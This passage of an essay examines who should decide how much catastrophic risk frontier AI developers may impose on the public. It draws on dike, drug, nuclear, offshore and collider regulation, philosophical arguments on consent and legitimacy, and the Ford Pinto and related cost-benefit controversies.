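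The engineers who advise on Dutch dikes do not claim the right to decide how much flood risk is acceptable. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016) explains the calculations at length but says that no calculation can settle how safe is safe enough, which it calls "an eminently societal and political issue". A large difference from AI is that no company profits from the flood risk, and the taxpayers who fund higher dikes are mostly the people who need them.

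### American medicines

Medicines have no single numerical limit on tolerable risk. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States runs the trials and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients.

Congress gave the agency this power in two steps. In 1937 a Tennessee firm dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and about 100 people died. A law passed the next year required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could sell it if the agency didn't object within a fixed period. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better data. In 1962 Congress required companies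 to prove that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's approval, so a drug could no longer reach the market just because the agency hadn't objected.

The FDA's handling of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, shows how a regulator weighs a drug's risks against its benefits. The makers suspended sales in 2005 after several patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Trials suggested that about 1 patient in 1,000 would get it. In 2006 an FDA advisory committee heard from patients, many of whom wanted the drug back, and recommended its return. The FDA agreed, but required every patient to join a monitoring programme.

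That risk is far higher than a nuclear regulator would allow for a plant's neighbours. It was acceptable because each patient could expect a benefit, be told of the danger and refuse the drug. Most people whom a frontier model might harm are more like the plant's neighbours, so the FDA's tolerance for dangerous medicines is a poor guide to how much risk they should have to bear.

### Safety cases in Britain

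Britain gives the operator a larger role. The law makes the operator of a dangerous site responsible for its safety, and the regulator does not design the precautions. A nuclear operator must write a safety case that satisfies the inspectors. It must meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 and also reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice that means paying for each further precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Behrens and Özcan note that the result can differ between sites and that the regulator has to judge each case individually.

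An operator therefore has real influence over how much risk its neighbours bear. It proposes the precautions, estimates the remaining risk and argues that further precautions would cost too much. A frontier developer could say that it does much the same when it writes a safety case.

But the British operator cannot approve its own safety case. According to HSE, a company needs a licence before it can start building, and consent at important steps after that. Operators have to shut down each reactor periodically, and they can't restart it until the inspectors agree. If a plant fails a basic requirement, the operator has to meet it even if the expense puts the company out of business. Google DeepMind, by contrast, approves its own safety cases.

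Offshore oil operators have worked under a similar system since the early 1990s. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. At the time, the government department that inspected platforms also promoted oil production. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that HSE take over oversight and that operators submit safety cases to it.

A safety case is unreliable unless competent people check it. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently written a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was badly done, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. Neither the Ministry of Defence nor its independent adviser caught the errors.

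### Standards that private bodies write

In many industries, private engineering societies write the technical rules that governments later enforce. One example is the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote its own boiler rules. About ten years after the explosion, the society published a code that other states could adopt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires nuclear plants to follow parts of that code.

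Committees that include people from the affected companies decide how thick a steel vessel must be, and so how likely it is to burst. This comes close to an industry choosing how much risk the public bears. The public also has limited access to the codes, because the societies usually hold the copyright. According to the NRC's history, readers who want a copy can buy one from the society or consult it in the agency's library in Maryland.

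Still, the code isn't binding until a public authority adopts it. The authority can choose which edition to adopt or add conditions, and the NRC does both. The committees also work within limits set by others. For example, a private code can specify the welds in a reactor vessel, but the NRC decided how much extra risk of death people living nearby should face.

### Particle colliders

Physics laboratories handle risk in the way closest to what frontier AI developers do now. In 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory opened a collider that smashes heavy atomic nuclei together, newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the Earth. One fear was that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of themselves. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to examine the danger, including Wit Busza, who led an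 experiment at the collider.

The four concluded that the theory ruled out a catastrophe. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Separately, three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used astronomical evidence to calculate that the chance of disaster was below 2 in 100 million, which they found reassuring.

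The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004). He multiplied the bound by the world's population, then about six billion, and got up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound in the Brookhaven review allowed up to 60,000. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may have been zero, as the Brookhaven physicists believed on other grounds. Kent objected that people had called the bounds small enough without asking what risks societies accept elsewhere. He calculated that a policy consistent with radiation protection would allow a yearly chance of global catastrophe of no more than about 1 in a million billion, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

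The physicists were probably right about strangelets. They were experts in estimating the chance of a disaster, but their training didn't cover how small that chance had to be. Nobody had given them a limit, so they compared the result with their own sense of what was negligible.

CERN used a similar procedure for its larger collider in 2008. Four of the five physicists who assessed its safety worked at CERN, and a committee of outside scientists that advises the laboratory reviewed their report. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit against the collider without deciding whether it was safe. Governments fund CERN and sit on its council, so public bodies were involved, but none had set a level of risk for the assessment to meet.

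### How long the systems took to build

Behrens and Özcan observe that risk limits often came "surprisingly late" and after an accident that drew public attention. They cite American dams, for which Congress passed a safety law in 1978 after several major failures.

The other cases mostly fit. Congress acted within about a year of each drug scandal, and the Dutch passed a law five years after the 1953 flood. The NRC settled its safety goals seven years after Three Mile Island, when American utilities had already run commercial reactors for almost three decades. The modern Dutch standard took even longer. Work on it began in the 1980s, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Implementing risk based flood defence standards* (2016), and it took effect in 2017. The Delta Programme's *Delta Decision* sets a 2050 deadline for protecting everyone behind the dikes to that level.

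Britain's tolerability limits are a partial exception. The country had a serious reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote down its limits three decades later because a planning inquiry had asked for them. A government can therefore set such limits without waiting for a new disaster at home, provided that some procedure requires it to consider the question.

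The NRC was able to learn from Three Mile Island, an accident that destroyed a reactor and frightened the country but caused no known deaths. The first serious AI accident may do more harm.

### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers propose how much risk is tolerable, and nuclear companies, drug makers and engineering societies do something similar. Frontier developers differ in that nobody outside the company has to agree before the public bears the risk. Among the other cases, only the colliders are similar in this way, but the people in charge of them thought the risk was practically nil, whereas Anthropic's table of recommendations is about dangers that the company takes seriously.

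Existing practice does not prove that public bodies should decide. Behrens and Özcan also chose industries with mature safety systems, so their sample was likely to show regulators in control. The cases do show that a company can be the main source of evidence about its product without making the final decision on how much danger is tolerable.

The older systems are hard to copy for AI, partly because its risks are harder to measure. Engineers can collect failure rates for pumps and valves, but there are no agreed statistics on how often a model helps someone build a weapon. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of frontier models, so a 0.1 per cent rule for AI would require the kind of estimate the NRC declined to make.

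This is a good reason to doubt that a numerical limit would work for AI now, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to companies. Regulators had the power to refuse reactor licences two decades before anyone could calculate a reactor's overall risk, and the FDA refuses drugs without a general numerical limit on risk.

Risks that cross borders are a harder problem. The Dutch parliament sets the standard for Dutch dikes, and nearly everyone at risk can vote for it. The NRC's figures cover people who live within ten miles of a plant. HSE admitted that its calculations left out French reactors, some of which could in principle contaminate southern England, and it treated that risk as a given. Everyone in the world is in the same position with frontier models built in other countries. An American regulator would have more standing than an American company to accept the risk on behalf of Americans,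 but the people of Kenya and Brazil have chosen neither.

HSE also faced the problem of rivals adding to a shared risk. It thought there must be some maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but could not say what it was. Competing utilities would propose new stations one at a time, and someone would have to judge the total each time. Frontier AI developers also release their models one at a time.

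AI also changes quickly, which makes slow rulemaking hard to apply to it. The NRC spent two years trying out its draft goals, long enough for several generations of AI models, and Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 in five months. The Dutch arrangement suggests one way to cope, since the basic limit on deaths stays in the act while ministers adjust the figures for each stretch of dike by decree. A legislature could likewise set how much risk of catastrophe it will tolerate from AI and let an agency update the tests for each new model without having to change the limit.

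## What are the arguments against a company making this choice, and how good are they?

In other dangerous industries, someone outside the company usually has the final say on risk. That custom alone doesn't show that frontier AI developers are wrong to keep the final say themselves, so critics need other arguments. The most common are that the people at risk haven't consented, that the companies have a financial interest in the decision, that they have no public mandate, and that the danger crosses borders.

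### People who never agreed to the risk

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and no sane passenger would agree.

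Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to release a model called GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe, and eight billion lives were at stake instead of four. The taxi driver also asked his passengers first, while Altman had asked few or none of the people he might be endangering. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver. The argument from consent goes like this:

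1. It is wrong to put people at a serious risk of death unless they have agreed to it.
2. Frontier developers put almost everyone at such a risk.
3. Almost nobody has agreed to it.
4. So frontier developers act wrongly.

Some people reject the second premise because they think AI catastrophe is a fantasy, but the companies' leaders can't easily make that objection. Häggström points out that Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023, and that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Their remarks were about AI development as a whole, so the risk from any single release could be much lower.

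The taxi comparison is less convincing on benefits, because five minutes are worth almost nothing, whereas a very capable model might help cure diseases. Häggström thinks the possible harm still far outweighs the hoped-for benefits, but someone could disagree with him on that and accept the rest of the comparison. The comparison therefore supports asking people more strongly than it supports any particular answer.

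The first premise also forbids far too much. Every driver slightly raises the chance that some pedestrian will die, and the pedestrians haven't agreed to it. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that a rule of actual consent would let you veto my driving and let me veto the coal fire that heats your house, "creating a society of stalemates". Häggström concedes that if everyone had a veto, the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop.

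One could defend the premise by saying that people have a right only against risks above some level, an approach that *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines. Hansson, borrowing from the philosopher Robert Nozick, objects that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so a theory of rights has no minimum size of harm, and it's hard to see where it would get a minimum probability. With AI, the level is also what's in dispute, so a company can't defend the level it chose by saying that people have no right against risks below it.

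A company might instead claim that people would agree if they thought about it carefully. Philosophers have asked what people would agree to if they chose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average. If Harsanyi is right, they might accept a small chance of disaster in return for large benefits, but if Rawls is right, they would probably refuse.

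Real people disagree just as much about how much risk to accept. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of human extinction from AI, partly because AI might prevent other disasters. Häggström doesn't state his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at 10% or more. He adds that anyone who applied the 2% limit to each release separately would soon accept a much higher total risk. After 35 releases at 2% each, the chance of extinction would be above one half, and no single company controls how many releases there will be.

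### What Hansson puts in place of a veto

Hansson keeps the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what could override it. A greater benefit to somebody else isn't enough, since that would allow a factory to endanger its neighbours whenever the owners gained more than the neighbours lost. Requiring each risky act to benefit the person it endangers would be too strict, because a stranger's car journey doesn't benefit the pedestrians it puts at risk.

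Hansson's solution is to look at the whole system of risks. I may drive near you because you may drive near me, and we both gain from a world with cars. People can also trade different kinds of risk. You might live near a factory whose product you don't use, while people near a distant factory put up with fumes from making something you do use. He also requires the system to be fair, because otherwise a society could give its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside it. Under his final rule, people may put someone at risk only within a fair system of shared risks that leaves her better off.

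Driving passes this test fairly well, because most people use roads and all drivers must obey the same speed limits. Frontier AI does less well, because almost nobody can release a frontier model, so most people bear this risk without imposing it on others. The companies also don't share a limit on risk. In the earlier example, Company A tolerates a hundred times as much as Company B.

The public does get something in return, since people use the models for work and study and governments can tax the profits. Someone in a rich country with good public services might reasonably think the system works to her advantage, but a farmer who has never used a chatbot has much less reason to think so. Hansson calls his rule a preliminary proposal and doesn't say how large a fair share would have to be, so the rule can't settle the matter by itself.

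Under this test, the argument from consent shows that a developer needs a justification it could give to each of the world's eight billion people, not permission from each of them. The developer can't create that justification alone, because a fair system needs common limits and some way of sharing the gains, and a company's policy binds only that company.

Hansson's rule also leaves open who should judge whether the system is fair. Häggström argues that the companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent". This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he wrote in 2025 that neither condition existed. He thinks companies need this consent even if nobody dies, because successful AI would still transform work and the rest of society. That argument is weaker, since personal computers also transformed work and society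 without a vote. The case for a vote is stronger when the harm could be large and permanent, because people couldn't reverse the decision afterwards.

### Private gains and public losses

In a later paper, *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), Hansson suggests sorting people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and he treats certain combinations of these roles as a warning sign. The leaders of a frontier developer decide on the risk and gain from taking it, while nearly all the people who bear it do neither.

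The conflict-of-interest argument is that people who would get much of the benefit from a risk but bear little of the harm shouldn't decide how large it is, because they will tend to accept too much. Frontier developers seem to be in that position. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could do more damage than any industry could pay for.

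A simplified example shows how much limited liability might matter. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to earn $20 billion from a release that could kill a million people. If we count each death as a loss of $10 million, the total loss is $10 trillion. The owners can lose only the value of the company, so they would break even at a 2% chance of disaster. If they had to pay for all the damage, they would break even at 0.2%, so limited liability would make them willing to accept ten times as much risk.

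But the company doesn't collect all the benefits either. If customers and others gained another $180 billion from the release, the total benefit would be $200 billion, and society would also break even at 2%. A company could therefore have the right incentives by luck, or even be too cautious. This reply gets weaker as the disaster gets larger. If the event killed 100 million people, the public would have to gain about $20 trillion from a single release before the company's incentives matched society's.

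Executives would also die in the worst disasters, and some of them started their companies because they were worried about safety, so they have reasons to be careful that the calculation leaves out. But Häggström describes how good intentions have added to the race. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. People who think their own company is the safest can easily conclude that it should take a risk before someone worse does.

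William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, thinks the conflict of interest isn't only financial. He argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people who have spent a lot of time and energy on building something, even on making it safe, "can't be trusted to really think critically" about its dangers. If he is right, turning a frontier developer into a charity wouldn't remove the conflict. At a minimum, he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision.

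Public officials can have conflicts of interest too. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power while it regulated it, and the British department that inspected oil platforms also wanted to increase oil production. A company also shouldn't have to close just because it could cause more damage than it would be liable for. American utilities are in a similar position, because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident, but they don't decide how safe a reactor has to be.

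*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends a stricter principle, that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm too great for anyone to realistically repair. If this applied no matter how small the probability, it would seem to forbid nuclear power as well as frontier AI. Few people would accept that, and anyone who rejects it needs someone to decide which risks of irreparable harm are small enough to allow.

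Conflict of interest is a good reason not to let the people who profit decide how much risk the public bears, but it doesn't show that a government in particular should decide. A private panel could also avoid the conflict if it had no stake in the company and had the power to refuse a release.

### Nobody elected the executives

Tristan Harris, a longtime critic of the technology industry, has complained that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent, according to an opinion column in the South African news site Daily Maverick. Voters never chose AI executives to decide how much danger the public should face, and can't remove them if they decide badly. If the people making such decisions need a mandate from the public and must answer to it, the executives have no standing to make them.

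This argument applies even if a company chooses a sensible level of risk. In *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss residents of Chandler, Arizona, who threw rocks at Google's experimental self-driving cars in 2018. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. None of the protesters was harmed, but Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the company wronged them, because it could decide how safe their streets were and they had no effective way to contest the decision.

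Maheshwari and Nyholm call this wrong *domination*, a term from the republican tradition in political philosophy. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any time. One could make the same criticism of Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Even if he is sincere, the public's protection then depends on what he and his colleagues believe.

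A company can reply that it is authorised to make this choice because the law allows it. Legislatures know about frontier AI and could forbid the release of a dangerous model at any time. On this view, by not acting they have decided to leave the matter to the companies, and critics who want a different decision should seek it through elections.

This argument has some merit. In a free society people don't need a licence for everything they do, and a legislature may sensibly wait until it understands a new technology. But a legislature may have set no limit for several reasons. Its members may have debated a limit and rejected it, failed to agree on one, or never considered the question. Only in the first case have they clearly decided anything about the level of risk, and a company that had lobbied against a bill would have a weak case for treating the bill's failure as public approval.

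California's Senate Bill 53 comes closer to a real decision, because the legislature knowingly left the thresholds to developers, but the act doesn't endorse any threshold they choose. Permission to do something also differs from the right to decide how dangerously to do it. For example, people who are allowed to drive can't choose their own speed limits.

A second reply is that companies already answer to shareholders, customers and, most importantly, courts. In the United States, someone who causes harm through carelessness can't escape liability by showing that everyone else was equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost its cargo. The tug's owners had no working radio, which was common at the time, but the court found them negligent because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a judge could find that an AI company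 had accepted unreasonable risk, even if it had followed its own policy and its rivals' policies were no better. Voluntary standards may help a court decide what was reasonable.

A company can be sued for harm it causes, so it isn't the final judge of its own conduct, and the threat of a lawsuit probably makes it more careful. But people who bear a risk that never turns into harm usually have no grounds to sue, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late.

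Shareholders can act earlier, at least where they have enough votes to replace the directors, but they own the profits, so they have much the same conflict of interest as the executives. Customers can leave, but they may prefer the company with fewer restrictions, and most of the people at risk aren't customers. Insurers and lenders might do better. Kierans and colleagues describe research which found that insurers and lenders increasingly look at how well nuclear operators govern themselves, and not only at whether they follow the rules. It is less clear what an insurer would do about a disaster too large to insure.

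Checks inside the company can also fail. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he was back within days. The dispute wasn't openly about a level of risk, but it showed how hard it could be for a board to remove a chief executive. Saunders lost confidence in both the board and the management. He also describes agreements under which departing employees could lose equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised OpenAI. He points out that the company could have dismissed a member of its Safety Advisory Group who disagreed with a release, then used such an agreement to stop them from warning the government. OpenAI took steps to undo the agreements after they became public.

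The companies are therefore accountable to some extent, but mostly to people who share their interests, or after the damage is done, so the argument about accountability largely holds. It also suggests a remedy, which is to give an outside body with a public mandate the power to block a release.

### The people in other countries

A government could supply that mandate, but only for its own citizens. The same problem has come up in research on dangerous viruses. In 2012 two teams published experiments in which they made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had the approval his institution required. Critics feared that the virus might escape and kill millions, most of them far from the laboratory.

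The US government later paused funding for some experiments of this kind, and its National Institutes of Health commissioned an ethical analysis from the bioethicist Michael Selgelid. In *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), Selgelid argues that decisions about such work should reflect ordinary citizens' values, including their attitudes to risk. He also argues that the work is more acceptable the more widely other countries accept it, because they share the danger. He treats both as matters of degree, so a lack of foreign approval counts against a project but doesn't by itself make it wrong.

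If the same reasoning applies to AI, the American government would represent about 4% of the people at risk when it gave approval. A company could argue in its defence that nobody can speak for the whole world, so its own lack of authority is not unusual.

The defence fails because authority can be partial. A government that approves a model represents some of the people at risk, while a company represents none. Governments can also make treaties and compensate each other, and they have to deal with other governments that object. Buchanan and Keohane judge an institution against its feasible alternatives, and by that standard a national regulator that consulted other countries would do better than a company that consulted nobody.

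People abroad would still have had no vote, so the argument from reach also counts against states. Under Hansson's idea of exchanging risks, its strength depends on whether countries impose similar risks on each other. France's reactors could contaminate southern England, but Britain has reactors too. Nearly all frontier AI developers are in a few countries, and other countries can't offer or withhold a comparable risk in return. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar complaint at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI's future couldn't be left to "a few countries" or "a few billionaires", the Daily Maverick reports.

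States have taken such gambles before. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied this and concluded it was very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, still called for more work. The US government had already tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 without asking other countries, and Saunders notes that even Congress knew little about the project. People abroad had no more say in that decision than they have in a company's release of an AI model.

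### Who decides and how safe the answer is

None of these arguments shows that a public body would choose a safer level of risk than the companies do. A government might accept more danger to stay ahead of a rival state, or because AI companies pay a lot of tax. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". Whether public bodies have the expertise to set a limit is a separate question.

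A well-informed public might also accept more risk than a cautious company. Saunders thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world would probably have been too high for the atomic test, while Aaronson would accept a 2% chance from AI. Voters could end up near either figure. If they chose 2%, one of Häggström's objections would no longer apply, but the other still would, because he thinks the present danger is far above any acceptable level, whoever approves it.

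The arguments also don't prove that a company should stop work until someone gives it a mandate. If its rivals carried on, stopping might leave the public in as much danger as before. Häggström replies that this explains why companies race but doesn't excuse them, and he likens racing to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players who each look after themselves both end up worse off. His criticism is fair to a company that does nothing to end the race, but less fair to one that publicly asks for binding limits on itself and its rivals. Even that company, though, would in the meantime still be deciding how much risk everyone else bears.

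## How has the public reacted when companies weighed deaths against costs or benefits?

Companies sometimes write down how they weighed danger to other people against money or other benefits. The best-known example is a Ford memorandum from the early 1970s, which valued each death at $200,000. It has hurt Ford's reputation for half a century, partly because many people misunderstand what it was for. A frontier developer that published its risk tolerance, as Stelling and colleagues would like, would be writing a similar document.

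### Ford's memorandum

Ford began selling the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in September 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, close to the bumper, so a collision from behind could crush the tank and spill fuel. *Pinto Madness* (1977), a Mother Jones magazine investigation, accused Ford of selling the car despite knowing this from its own crash tests. The article estimated that at least 500 people had burned to death as a result.

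Mother Jones (1977) also printed figures from an internal memorandum it had obtained, in which Ford's staff argued against a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks. The staff estimated how many deaths, injuries and fires the rule would prevent, gave each a dollar value, and compared the total with the cost of changing the vehicles.

| | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
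| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | about $49.5 million |
| Cost of changing cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | about $137 million |

By this reckoning, each dollar spent on the change would bring 36 cents of benefit, so the rule wasn't worth having.

The result depended heavily on the inputs. Mother Jones quoted a burns specialist who estimated that ten people survive a car fire with burns for every one who dies. Using that ratio raises the number of injuries from 180 to 1,800 and the benefits to about $158 million, so the rule passes Ford's cost-benefit test. Even with 180 injuries, the rule passes if a life is valued at more than about $690,000.

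The $200,000 figure came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, which had valued a life at $200,725 in 1972. About $173,000 of that was the economy's lost future output, according to a teaching case from AGSM, an Australian business school, so the figure took little account of how much people want to stay alive. The US Department of Transportation now uses a value above $13 million. Even adjusted for inflation, that value would have made the benefits in Ford's table about twice the costs.

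### What the juries did

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. After a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant (Tamura's 1981 appeal opinion, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*). The trial judge thought the punitive damages excessive. According to Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*, he required Grimshaw to accept $3.5 million instead or face a new trial.

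The appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981. It found evidence that Ford knew from crash tests how dangerous the car was, could have fixed it cheaply, and put off doing so after weighing deaths and injuries against profits. The court therefore objected both to Ford's decision and to how Ford made it.

Another jury acquitted Ford in 1980. Indiana prosecutors had charged the company with reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto in 1978. Epstein, a law professor, writes that Ford had the trial moved about fifty miles because of the risk of local prejudice. According to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017), jurors said later that they thought Ford had been negligent, but not to the degree that Indiana's homicide law required. The acquittal did little to improve Ford's reputation, and writers kept using the Pinto as the standard example of a company that puts profit above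 life.

### Schwartz's correction

In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz showed that Ford's memorandum covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by every manufacturer in the United States, 12.5 million vehicles in all. It dealt with fires after rollovers, whereas the car in the Grimshaw case had been hit from behind. Ford's staff wrote it to persuade NHTSA, using the agency's own value for a life, and left out what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits. The Pinto was already on sale by then, so the memorandum can't explain how Ford designed it. In the popular version, Ford worked out that paying the families of dead Pinto drivers would be cheaper than fixing the car.

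Schwartz also questioned how dangerous the car was. Federal investigators had counted 27 deaths from fires after rear-end collisions, far fewer than the 500 in Mother Jones. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics article that relies on his research, reports 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million Pintos each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto's overall death rate was slightly below the average for cars of its size.

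These figures don't clear Ford, because the complaint was specifically about rear-end fires. Another Ford analysis found that the Pinto's death rate in such fires was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars, though Schwartz warned against concluding much from it. The crash tests and the cheap fixes in Grimshaw's case are also evidence against Ford, whatever the memorandum was for.

Ford had used a public agency's number in an argument addressed to the government, but this gave it very little protection from criticism. Mother Jones told its readers where the $200,000 came from, but it also claimed that the car industry had pressed the agency to produce the figure, and it accused the regulators of thinking like businessmen. The magazine believed that other car makers made similar calculations, and wrote that Ford was just the only one "careless enough to let such an embarrassing calculation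 slip into public records".

### Mock jurors and the price of doing the sums

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies how people value risks to their lives, suspected that juries were punishing companies for analysing risks at all. His paper *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) discusses verdicts that seemed to support him, including one from 1999 in which a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) after passengers suffered severe burns in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. In 1973, a GM engineer had calculated that deaths from fires cost about $2.40 per car, valuing each life at $200,000. A judge later cut the award to around $1 billion.

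The other verdict concerned Sergio Jimenez, aged six, who died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had estimated that a better latch would cost $100,000 once plus 50 cents a vehicle, and had judged the risk too small to justify the expense. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeal court later overturned. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with one dead child, when they should compare the cost of changing every vehicle with the number of deaths the change would prevent.

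Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a car accident. He varied whether the company had analysed the risk beforehand and what kind of analysis it had done. Some companies had used government agencies' methods and found that a safety improvement would cost more than it was worth. These companies faced punitive damages more often, although a sound analysis should have helped them if people judged only whether the decision was sensible.

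The penalty also rose when the company had put a higher value on life, even though a company that values a life at $3 million will pay for safety measures that a company using $800,000 would reject. Viscusi argues that the larger number gave people a higher starting point when they chose the size of the award.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply in the same journal, the psychologist Robert MacCoun wrote that the result shouldn't surprise anyone after the uproar over the Pinto. If he is right, the experiment may partly measure what Americans had learned from that case, and people elsewhere might respond differently.

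In later experiments, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost. This time, how much they punished them depended on how the lawyers presented the analysis, which suggests that the reaction isn't fixed. Viscusi also gave cases to state judges, who were less inclined than jurors to treat any risk at all as unacceptable (*Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*).

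These follow-ups come from the same researcher. His respondents read short descriptions, whereas a real jury hears weeks of evidence and argues about it. Exxon also helped to fund a wider group of mock-jury studies in which Viscusi took part, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on that research because of that funding.

A written analysis also proves that the company knew about the danger. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for defendants who disregarded a risk they were aware of. A juror could therefore reasonably punish a company that wrote such an analysis more than one that may have missed the danger, even if the juror isn't horrified at putting a price on life.

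### Trade-offs people refuse to consider

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, found some of that horror in an experiment. Some participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend $1 million to save a five-year-old boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. Others read about an administrator who could save only one of two dying children. The researchers also varied whether the administrator decided quickly or after long thought.

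People thought better of a decision-maker who took his time choosing between two children, but worse of one who took his time choosing between a child and money, even if he saved the child in the end. Tetlock calls the choice between a child and money a *taboo trade-off* because it sets something people hold sacred against something they can buy and sell. People seem to think a decent person wouldn't need to consider it.

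By the ordinary standards of safety engineering, a company that spends six months deciding how many deaths it could tolerate is doing better than one that never considers the question. But Tetlock's participants might have judged the first company more harshly.

The administrator's money could also have paid for other patients' treatment, so even the taboo choice may have weighed lives against lives. Frontier developers could make a similar point, since a model that helps a terrorist may also speed up the search for a vaccine. Tetlock's results suggest that people would be more willing to consider a comparison of lives with lives than one of lives with revenue. The comparison might still be dishonest, because nobody can yet estimate well how many deaths a model would cause or prevent, and a company that expects to earn billions from the model has a reason to overstate how much it would help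 with the vaccine.

### General Motors and the missing calculation

GM later had a scandal that didn't involve a memorandum like Ford's. In some of its small cars, a knock or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition key while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM had received complaints about stalling by 2005 but didn't start recalling the cars until 2014. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

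GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. He reported that engineers had considered several repairs in 2005 and rejected them, partly because of the cost. They had classed the stalling as an inconvenience for customers and hadn't understood that it also switched off the airbags. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said he had found no evidence that any employee had traded safety against cost. This may be true in a narrow sense, because the engineers had considered the price of a new part without weighing it against any deaths.

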